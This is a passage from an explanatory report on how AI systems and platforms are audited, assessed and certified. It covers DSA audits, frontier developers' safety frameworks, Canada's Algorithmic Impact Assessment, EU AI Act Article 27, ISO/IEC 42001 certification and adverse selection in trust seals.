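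Platforms must carry out a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks they have identified. At least three audits, covering AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. These recommendations address the design of the control rather than its operation. As Albert points out, the auditors did not suggest that a particular launch should have had an assessment, so we can't tell from the audits whether staff had skipped one that was needed.

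The auditors had few settled standards to apply. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some benchmarks for compliance came from the platforms themselves. Solarova and colleagues add that the rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no specific thresholds.

To see what auditors accepted in practice, Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty they studied bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform separated minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age users had stated, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult.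 YouTube, Facebook and Instagram all received positive conclusions.

Platforms must also let users change how the recommender system selects content. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that the option existed and was easy to reach, but an option that did nothing could pass this check. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, which is closer to a system test. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to its recommender systems during the audit period, and they gave a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues saw a pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions, while those who made unsupported claims gave positive ones.

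This pattern comes from only four reports, and the auditors may have described their methods more fully in confidential annexes. Solarova and colleagues also advocate having auditors simulate users and record how the algorithm responds, so they have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of the current approach. Still, research they cite used such tests and found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok explained its recommendations would have missed this.

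### When an auditor is critical

Some auditors declined to judge the most contested cases. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating the same obligation. It said the Commission might hold relevant evidence the auditor had not seen. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received such "disclaimers of opinion" on their systemic risk duties.

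FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave its conclusions despite an open investigation and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties. It criticised X for not properly assessing how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert acknowledges that the DSA does not require a platform to keep the same auditor, and that some other EU rules require rotation. X's motives can therefore only be inferred, but the case shows that a platform can reject a critical audit and hire a more cautious auditor the next year.

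*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) summarised the early publications from the third round, which was still incomplete on December 1, 2026. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore judge a company's decisions as well as its paperwork, at least when the missing safeguard is obvious. But the first negative rating did not change Pornhub's position, and Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not address whether platforms keep their users safe.

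### The safety frameworks of frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written policies that could serve as criteria for a governance review. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study by the organisation SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

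Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Audit was a particular weakness, with seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scoring zero for internal audit. The table gives the audit scores of the eight companies whose frameworks mentioned outside review or expertise.

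| Company | Internal audit | External review | What the framework said about outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% | Yearly audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | Roughly yearly compliance reviews, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | Outside security testing and red teaming |
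| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | Recognition of its value, without a concrete commitment |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |

Anthropic scored highly for external review, but its policy limited outside compliance reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that staff had run the required evaluations, written the required reports and obtained approval, but the review would not cover whether the safeguards worked. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of this policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

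The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which received the highest score for external review. They assessed only what companies had committed to in their frameworks, so a company could score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well while breaking its promises. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. The study therefore examined part of the design of these companies' controls but could not examine their operation.

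### Did anyone act on the results?

Even with access to internal records, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a governance committee influences decisions. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a committee can hold meetings without any record of it ever having changed a deployment decision. A reviewer can ask which releases the committee considered and what it decided about each. If it approved all 40 updates to the sifting tool, engineers may have fixed every problem beforehand because they expected scrutiny, or the committee may have approved whatever it received. The test reports can help distinguish these explanations. If the committee approved several updates without comment after they had failed the bias test, it probably wasn't paying much attention.

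The best argument for governance reviews is that they can compare test results with later decisions. Suppose testers find that the sifting tool rejects 4% of qualified applicants, above the company's limit of 3%, and the company launches it anyway. Testing the tool again might show that the problem remains, but not whether anyone read the first report, who approved the launch or what reasons they gave. Engineers may have tried to fix the tool and failed, or nobody may have told them about the problem. Only an examination of the organisation can establish which happened, unless someone inside discloses it. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that, without independent auditing, outsiders can't distinguish an AI developer that has good practices but publishes little from one that makes detailed commitments and doesn't keep them.

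A good governance review is only indirect evidence about the system. It gives some reason to expect staff to notice failures and respond to them, but nobody can yet say how strong that reason is. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects. The company could also follow its release procedure perfectly and still put a biased sifting tool into use if the bias test left out the applicants the tool treats worst.

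## What does an impact assessment ask that a test cannot answer?

A system can pass every test, and the organisation can follow every procedure, without anyone having decided whether to use the system. In San José, California, companies trained computer vision software on images of the city's streets. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* reports that the software was meant to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

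Suppose the software found every such vehicle without error. The city would then have a map of where homeless people sleep. Outreach workers could use it to offer them beds, or the police could use it to move them on. The software would get a perfect test score in both cases, but if the police had the map, greater accuracy would make the harm worse because fewer people would escape notice. The people in the vehicles never use the software, may not know it exists, and would have no error to complain about.

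Data & Society, a research institute, was already working with the city's digital privacy office on an impact assessment process through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Residents had raised concerns that measuring accuracy could not have resolved.

### From a description to a decision

The company with the sifting tool would begin its assessment by writing down what the tool is for, who acts on its rankings, how many applications it handles and what the company would do without it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) recommends identifying affected groups, data sources, alternatives and exit options before deployment. If the company could hire two more recruiters for the price of the tool, the people deciding whether to deploy it should know that.

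The assessors then list the people affected, including applicants, recruiters and, less obviously, people who never use the system. If a blind jobseeker gives up because her screen reader can't read the application form, the company has no record of her, so a test on last year's applications would not include her.

Next they trace the good and bad effects the tool could have on each group. Suppose a test found that the tool rejects 4% of qualified applicants. If ten local employers each used a different tool with that error rate, and the errors were unrelated, almost no qualified person would be rejected by all ten. If all ten used the same tool, and it always gave the same answer about the same person, they would all reject the same 4%. The test result is 4% in both cases, but in the second, some qualified people could be unable to find work in their town.

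Assessors have to judge how severe and how likely each harm would be. Test results help with likelihood. For severity, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points to proposals that also consider how long an interference with someone's rights lasts and whether it is reversible. For example, missing one interview is a smaller harm than being out of work for a year. Some organisations score severity and likelihood from one to five and multiply the scores. This is convenient, but it gives a rare, irreversible harm (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5).

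Consultation should come early enough to change the plan. Disabled applicants might tell the company about the screen reader, and recruiters might admit that they never look below the top ten. The company can then choose measures such as a second way to apply, human review of some rejected applications or a way to appeal. Somebody with the authority to stop the project has to judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable and decide whether to go ahead, go ahead with changes or drop it.

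If the project goes ahead, the company sets a date for review. It should reopen the assessment before then if the model, provider or context changes materially, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends.

### Whose risk?

Many companies already do risk assessments, which can look nearly identical to impact assessments on paper but may be about risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits, lost contracts and bad publicity. These risks overlap with harms to other people when those people can sue or complain publicly. Applicants who never learn that a machine rejected them pose little legal risk to the company, however much they have lost, and people sleeping in vehicles are unlikely to hire a lawyer. An assessor can usually tell the two kinds of assessment apart by checking whose losses are rated as severe.

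*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), by CDEI, the UK government unit later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, says outside expertise is useful in an open-ended inquiry like an impact assessment. It does not treat independence as strictly necessary, because the work depends on judgement and detailed knowledge of the setting. It also warns against using impact assessments as compliance checks, which makes the assessments burdensome.

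An impact assessment is also a forecast, which a later impact evaluation can check against what happened. If the company expected 1% of rejected applicants to appeal and 9% do, either the tool is worse than expected or the assessors misjudged how applicants would react.

### An idea from environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, made impact assessment a routine legal requirement in the United States. Federal agencies had to write a statement of the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams and highways, before approving them. The act did not forbid harmful projects. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that it prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones.

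In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed a similar procedure for public agencies that use automated decision systems. Each agency would assess its own systems, but it would also disclose them to the public before acquiring them, invite comments, give outside researchers access and let affected people challenge the results.

The analogy with environmental assessment is imperfect because engineers can measure the water in a wetland before and after building a road, but there is no agreed unit for the loss of dignity or opportunity. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) treats impacts and harms as separate components of the assessment process. Roughly, an impact is something assessors record, and a harm is something that happens to a person. If the assessors' form has no place for a particular harm, their score will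 leave it out.

### How Canada scores a system

The best-documented impact assessment in use is the Canadian federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, in force since 2019. It is an online questionnaire for systems that make administrative decisions about the public or help officials make them. Departments complete it when design begins and again before the system goes into use, and they must publish the final results.

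As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

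Suppose a department's answers add up to 93 risk points:

93 / 169 ≈ 55%, which is level III.

To qualify for the deduction it needs 62 mitigation points, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. If it has them:

93 × 0.85 ≈ 79, and 79 / 169 ≈ 47%, which is level II.

With 61 mitigation points, the system would stay at level III. There is no partial credit.

The level determines the department's duties. The table lists some of the main ones from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

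| Level | Score | Final decision | Notice to the public | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | Plain-language notice | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | A human must decide | Notice and published documentation | The department's deputy head |
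| IV: very high | 76–100% | A human must decide | Notice and published documentation | The Treasury Board |

Systems at levels II to IV also need a published peer review or a published summary of one, and level IV requires at least two experts. People refused a benefit at level III or IV must receive a plain-language explanation. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias and telling people how to challenge a decision.

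In the worked example, reaching 62 mitigation points removes the requirements for a human decision-maker and the deputy head's approval. Relaxing the rules makes some sense for a department that has managed its risks well, but a department could in principle reach 62 without consulting anyone, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points.

The weights are debatable too. Questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points for anything else would score 31%, or level II. A real system is unlikely to get such a lopsided result, but the example shows how much the final score depends on things other than the system's effects on people. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department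 can lower its score on a risk question by not finding out the answer.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff prioritise employment insurance work gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, but even without one, the system was at level I, so it needed no peer review or notice.

### Article 27 and ISO/IEC 42005

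The EU AI Act is narrower about who must carry out an assessment. Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists these deployers as public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set the terms of life and health insurance. The duty will apply to most of these uses from December 2, 2027, after the postponement described in Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

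Whether the Act requires this assessment for the sifting tool depends on who uses it. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but an ordinary private employer would not have to carry out the assessment, while a city council using the same software to hire its staff would.

The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
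- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

According to the summary in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, but must update it when the facts change. If the deployer has already done a data protection impact assessment, the new assessment complements it. Reuse saves work, but a software provider in another country won't know which groups in a particular city have reason to distrust the city council.

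*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that Article 27 implements the assessment of rights only indirectly. The six parts support this reading. A council could complete them by describing the risk of wrongful rejection and its complaints procedure, without saying which right was at stake or whether the interference was justified, though a conscientious council would cover both.

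After finishing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, but does not have to wait for its approval. Article 27 does not require the deployer to publish the full assessment, although other provisions of the Act require public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers the whole assessment process, including when to assess, who is responsible, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer scrutiny, how to record benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse, and who approves the result. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, it has no common scoring formula, so two organisations could follow it and get results that cannot be compared. Organisations cannot be certified against it because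 it contains recommendations rather than requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, does require organisations to have a process for assessing how their AI systems affect individuals and society, and 42005 offers a way to do this.

### What completed assessments look like

Canada publishes its assessments, which makes them unusually easy to study, but there are not many of them. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studies data and privacy, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full register of 409 AI systems that the government released in November 2025. The register came later than the count of assessments and includes early projects. In addition, 86% of its systems are for internal use, and many of these may not be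 involved in decisions about the public. The difference between the two counts therefore does not mean that nearly 400 assessments are missing.

The quality of the assessments seems to depend heavily on who completes them. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that, according to Canadian officials, IT staff often ran the early assessments and the results improved when departments used multidisciplinary teams. This makes sense given what the assessments ask, since an engineer may know exactly how a model handles data but have little idea how a refused benefit would affect a family.

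*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed assessment of a Canadian tool that analyses employee reviews. It found seemingly subjective yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, and little discussion of why the system might produce undesirable effects. A reader could learn whether officials considered the stakes high or low, but not how they had reached that view.

The most detailed study, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), compares the published assessment and peer review of a visitor visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. The immigration department scored the system at level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only favourable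 findings.

Only nine of the 65 risk questions required a written explanation. The department reported bias tests, audit trails and an analysis of effects by gender, but much of the supporting material was not public, so outsiders could not check it. The department had consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. The study doesn't mention consulting applicants, although the lawyers may well have raised applicants' concerns.

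The applicants' posts show what the department might have heard. Many were about waiting, and mentioned weddings, job offers and parents hoping to visit. One woman wanted her parents with her when her baby was due in November. The visa study argues that the assessment did not adequately treat delay as a harm. It also points out that automatic approval mostly speeds up applications that were already straightforward, so applicants facing the most uncertainty may benefit least.

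The evidence for this is limited. The researchers collected 3,227 posts, but only about 5% came from groups specifically about visitor visas, and Reddit users aren't a representative sample of applicants. The posts also don't show that the sorting system caused anyone's delay. If it saves officers time on simple cases, they could spend that time on complicated ones, and everyone might wait less. The department could find out by comparing each applicant group's waiting times before and after launch. The assessment's failure to address this question is a more serious criticism than anything the posts show.

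### Form-filling, and how to prevent it

The main objection to self-assessment is that it turns into form-filling. The staff who complete the form usually want the project to go ahead, and in Canada their answers determine how much extra work they will have. A level III score requires a human decision-maker for every case and the deputy head's approval. A few optimistic answers to questions such as whether the stakes are "very high" may be enough to avoid that score without anyone lying.

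Candour can also harm a firm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that documenting a system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses, and that a documented risk left unaddressed can do more damage than one the firm never acknowledged. They discuss companies' disclosures in general, but the same incentive would lead an organisation to publish a vague assessment.

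Defenders of impact assessment reply that publication, outside review and the power to stop the project change these incentives. The evidence is clearest for publication. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* describes an immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments when working for clients. Researchers could also challenge the visa system's "little to no impact" rating because the department had published it. Even a thin assessment can therefore be useful if it commits an organisation to a statement that others can dispute.

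Outside review has a more mixed record. Under the Government of Canada's peer review guide (2025), reviewers of systems at levels II to IV check the assessment and its supporting documents. In the visa case, Canada's National Research Council mainly reviewed the modelling. It praised the simple decision tree, a model that sorts cases using explicit rules, but suggested experimenting with more complex methods. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The advice was useful, but it was closer to an opinion on the model than a review of how the system would affect applicants.

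The most direct answer to the objection would be to give someone the power to stop the project, provided they are willing to use it. Canada's directive gives that power to the deputy head at level III and the Treasury Board at level IV. The visa system was at level II, so it needed neither approval. This is awkward because the department's own answers determine whether anyone senior has to approve the system. At level II, the peer reviewers may be the only outsiders who check those answers before launch, so that check is at least as important as their opinion of the model.

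## What does a certificate actually certify?

A certifier attests that an AI system meets a defined set of requirements, whereas Canada's peer reviewers comment on a system without attesting to this. The certificate is a short statement that the certifier issues after examining the system, though people easily mistake it for the examination itself. A reader still has to find out what the certifier examined and how.

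### From selection to surveillance

ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard from ISO/IEC (2020), divides conformity assessment into several functions. If the company with the sifting tool wanted a product certificate, the work might go like this:

1. Selection. The certifier chooses what to examine, such as version 4 of the tool and 3,000 past applications.
2. Determination. Testers run the applications through the tool and record the results. For other objects, auditors or inspectors might establish the facts instead.
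3. Review. Someone considers whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient. If the requirements cover all kinds of jobs and the 3,000 applications were all for warehouse work, it isn't.
4. Decision. The certifier concludes that the evidence does or does not demonstrate that the tool meets the requirements.
5. Attestation. If it does, the certifier issues a statement saying so.
6. Surveillance. The certifier repeats some of the checks from time to time to keep the statement valid.

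The fifth step is called certification when an independent third party carries it out. A company that pays a laboratory to test its tool gets a test report from the second step, which is not a certificate even if the report is excellent.

A company's own statement that its tool meets the requirements is called a declaration, even if a consultant did the checking under the company's control. A large customer might also audit the company and state that it is satisfied, but the standard has no special term for this second-party statement.

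Accreditation means that an independent body has attested that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. *ISO 42001 FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, names Schellman as AWS's certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as the body that accredits Schellman. The board attests to Schellman's competence to certify, not to Amazon's AI.

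According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees", so a customer who wants compensation when a certified tool fails needs a contract that provides for it.

### Management systems, products and persons

A product certificate for the sifting tool would cover the tool's own properties, such as its error rate. A management system certificate would cover the policies and processes the company uses to build and run its AI. A personal certificate would cover what one employee knows or can do.

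Only management systems can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that even a sole trader's certificate covers their management system, not their personal competence.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Under clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, the organisation must define the context and scope of its management system, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, provide resources, control its operations, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's guide. These controls cover areas such as data quality, the AI system's life cycle, information for users and relations with suppliers.

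The organisation decides which controls apply, based on its risks, and records its choices in a "statement of applicability". It also sets its own objectives. The standard contains no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, so two certified companies could hold their sifting tools to very different limits.

The organisation also chooses the scope. According to AIQI Consortium, the scope may be a single department, and a new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable policies and structures are in place. Nexurion's guide says the organisation must run the management system long enough for the certifier to sample evidence. Both can be true, because a company can hold risk meetings and approve designs before it has a customer. But a certificate from that period would be very weak evidence of how the company handles complaints.

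Certifiers have some control over the scope. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces a rule requiring certifiers to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A company therefore shouldn't be able to get the department that writes its policies certified while leaving out the one that trains its models.

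### The audit and the visits afterwards

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors study the design of the management system, mainly through its documents, and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the organisation has put the system into practice and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. This audit is a governance review that uses a published standard as its criteria and can lead to a certificate.

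Auditors classify each failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor "nonconformity". Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major ones. For minor ones, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct them, so a newly certified company may still have known problems. The person who decides whether to grant the certificate cannot be one of the auditors.

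A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once in each calendar year between full audits, and the first visit must come within 12 months of the certification decision. These surveillance audits cover complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and the company's use of the certificate in its advertising, but they need not cover the whole management system. In the third year, the certifier audits the whole system again before renewing the certificate.

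The company must promptly report changes that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. Replacing the model behind the sifting tool would not necessarily be such a change. If the company followed its release procedure each time, it could replace the model six times between visits and its certificate could remain valid throughout.

### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifiers of management systems. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, because it could then be judging its own advice. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach public courses if it gives only generic information.

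An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that covers these audits. One year of AI experience is not much for someone who may have to judge whether engineers took a test result seriously. The audit team as a whole must be competent to audit the client's systems, and can bring in technical experts.

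The standard also sets a method for calculating how long the audit should take. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an accountancy firm that performs such audits, gives estimates in auditor-days (two auditors working for three days make six). Some of its figures are below. An "AI producer" is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying AI products.

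| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Organisation with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

The headcount includes contractors and supporting staff, with part-time work on AI converted to full-time equivalents. If the sifting company has a headcount of 30, and both builds its tool and uses it for its own hiring, it should expect about 11.5 auditor-days.

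The certifier also considers the company's complexity and risks, but the starting figure depends on the number of staff, not the number of people the company's systems affect. A team of eight could run a tool that screens a million applicants a year and start from 6.5 days. That is enough time to trace several releases through the records, but it is unlikely to be enough to also test the tool thoroughly, which the standard doesn't require.

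### Reading a certificate

A valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier supports the conclusion that, on the date of the decision, an independent body judged from a sample of evidence that the organisation's AI management system met the standard within the stated scope. The reader can also expect the certifier to visit the organisation every year while the certificate remains valid.

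A management system certificate does not show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. A company with a certified quality system can still make a bad product, and the auditors may never have run the AI system. The certificate also does not show that the company obeys the law. According to the general rules in NABCB's checklist, "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit", and EU law requires a separate conformity assessment for some AI systems.

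The most likely misunderstanding is that a certificate approves a product. To prevent this, ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and it bars companies from putting the certifier's mark on a product. But companies often describe their certificates by naming products. The full heading of Salesforce's web page *ISO 42001:2023* lists the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. This helps customers check whether the management system covers the product they use, but someone reading quickly could easily conclude that an auditor had approved Agentforce.

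A reader can answer such questions by reading the scope statement word by word. Suppose the sifting company's certificate covers "the design and development of applicant-ranking models at the Manchester office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3".

- "Design and development" leaves out operating the tool for customers, so the auditors may not have looked at how the company handles applicants' complaints.
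- "Applicant-ranking models" leaves out the company's other product, which scores video interviews.
- "At the Manchester office" leaves out the team in another city that prepares the training data, although the auditors should have checked how Manchester manages its dependence on that team.
- "Version 3" identifies the list of controls that the company declared applicable. The certificate doesn't reproduce this list, so a customer has to ask for it and for the reasons behind any exclusions.

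The reader should then check the expiry date, the certifier's name and whether an accreditation body recognises that certifier for this standard. A suspended certificate looks the same as a valid one, so it is worth asking the certifier, which must confirm a certificate's status on request.

Company announcements are a poor substitute for the certificate. AWS writes that an independent third party has validated that it is "taking proactive steps" to manage AI's risks and opportunities, which is close to what the audit can support. It adds that customers gain further assurance about its "commitment to responsible AI", but a commitment is harder to audit. AWS directs readers to the certificate for the list of covered services. Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and makes it available through its online Trust Center.

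### Certificates for a system or service

Some schemes certify the system or service itself. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs one called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. IEEE uses the same name for a certification of professionals, so a buyer needs to check whether a certificate covers the supplier's product or only an employee. The Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label applies to a digital service and is meant for the service's users. Its criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users.

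For an employer choosing a sifting tool, a certificate of this kind is more relevant than one for the supplier's management system, because an assessor has checked the tool itself against stated criteria. The certificate is also more likely to go out of date when the supplier changes the tool.

ISO/IEC allow a product certification scheme to take a company's ISO/IEC 42001 management system certificate into account to avoid repeating work. The product certifier could accept that the company has a sound release process and spend its time testing what the company releases.

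### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argued in July 2026 that even these schemes leave out what matters most, whether an AI system does more good than harm in use. They compared ten instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels, and rated each strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The table shows four of them.

| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Lifecycle | Market signal |
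|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD AI Principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety benchmark | None | Partial | Partial | None |
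| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | Partial | None |

No instrument was strong on impact, and none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label scored strongly as a market signal, meaning something buyers and the public can recognise and act on.

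These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are debatable. The researchers give ISO/IEC 42001 no credit as a market signal, yet AWS, Salesforce and Anthropic all publicise their certificates, presumably because customers care about them. The paper also refers to eight dimensions, but its table has seven. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper and has one of the researchers as an affiliate, is using it to promote certification. The finding about benefits is still easy to believe, because most of these instruments were never meant to measure benefits.

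The proposed certificate would have tiers. A company could reach the lowest by having an independent body verify evidence that many responsible developers already have, such as safety evaluations, incident records and monitoring logs. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes. The sifting company might have to show that employers using its tool interview more suitable candidates than similar employers who don't, and that no group of applicants is worse off.

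Papakonstantinou and colleagues offer the lowest tier as an answer to the objection that outcomes are too hard to measure. But this tier would still have the weaknesses they see in pre-release tests, described earlier. An outsider could verify that a developer had reported its results honestly, but that would not make the tests any better. Buyers would also need to understand that the lowest tier mostly certifies tests and procedures. If they didn't, they would have roughly the misunderstanding that the scheme is supposed to correct.

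### Why buyers discount every claim

The economic part of their argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", whose main example was used cars. Suppose half the sifting tools on the market are carefully made and worth $100,000 a year to an employer, and half are careless imitations worth $40,000. All the suppliers claim to be responsible. An employer who can't tell the tools apart will pay no more than the average, $70,000.

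A careful supplier that spends $80,000 a year on its tool loses money at that price, so it leaves the market or cuts back on safety. Employers eventually notice that the remaining tools are worse and offer only $40,000. By then, careful suppliers have disappeared, even though employers would have paid enough to keep them.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues believe something like this is happening in AI. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good. This is a small survey of investors' opinions and doesn't show that careful companies are failing. But it fits the theory's premise that people with money to spend can't recognise the quality they say they want.

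A certificate could solve the problem if careful suppliers could get one more easily than careless suppliers. If both can buy one, careless suppliers may want it more because they need a reputation more.

### When the seal attracted the wrong sites

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this idea on websites. The best-known certifier at the time, TRUSTe, awarded a privacy seal that sites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman reasoned that the seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if

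P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site).

In words, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones.

To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Among about half a million of the most popular sites, Edelman compared the ratings of those on TRUSTe's membership list with the ratings of the rest.

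| | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

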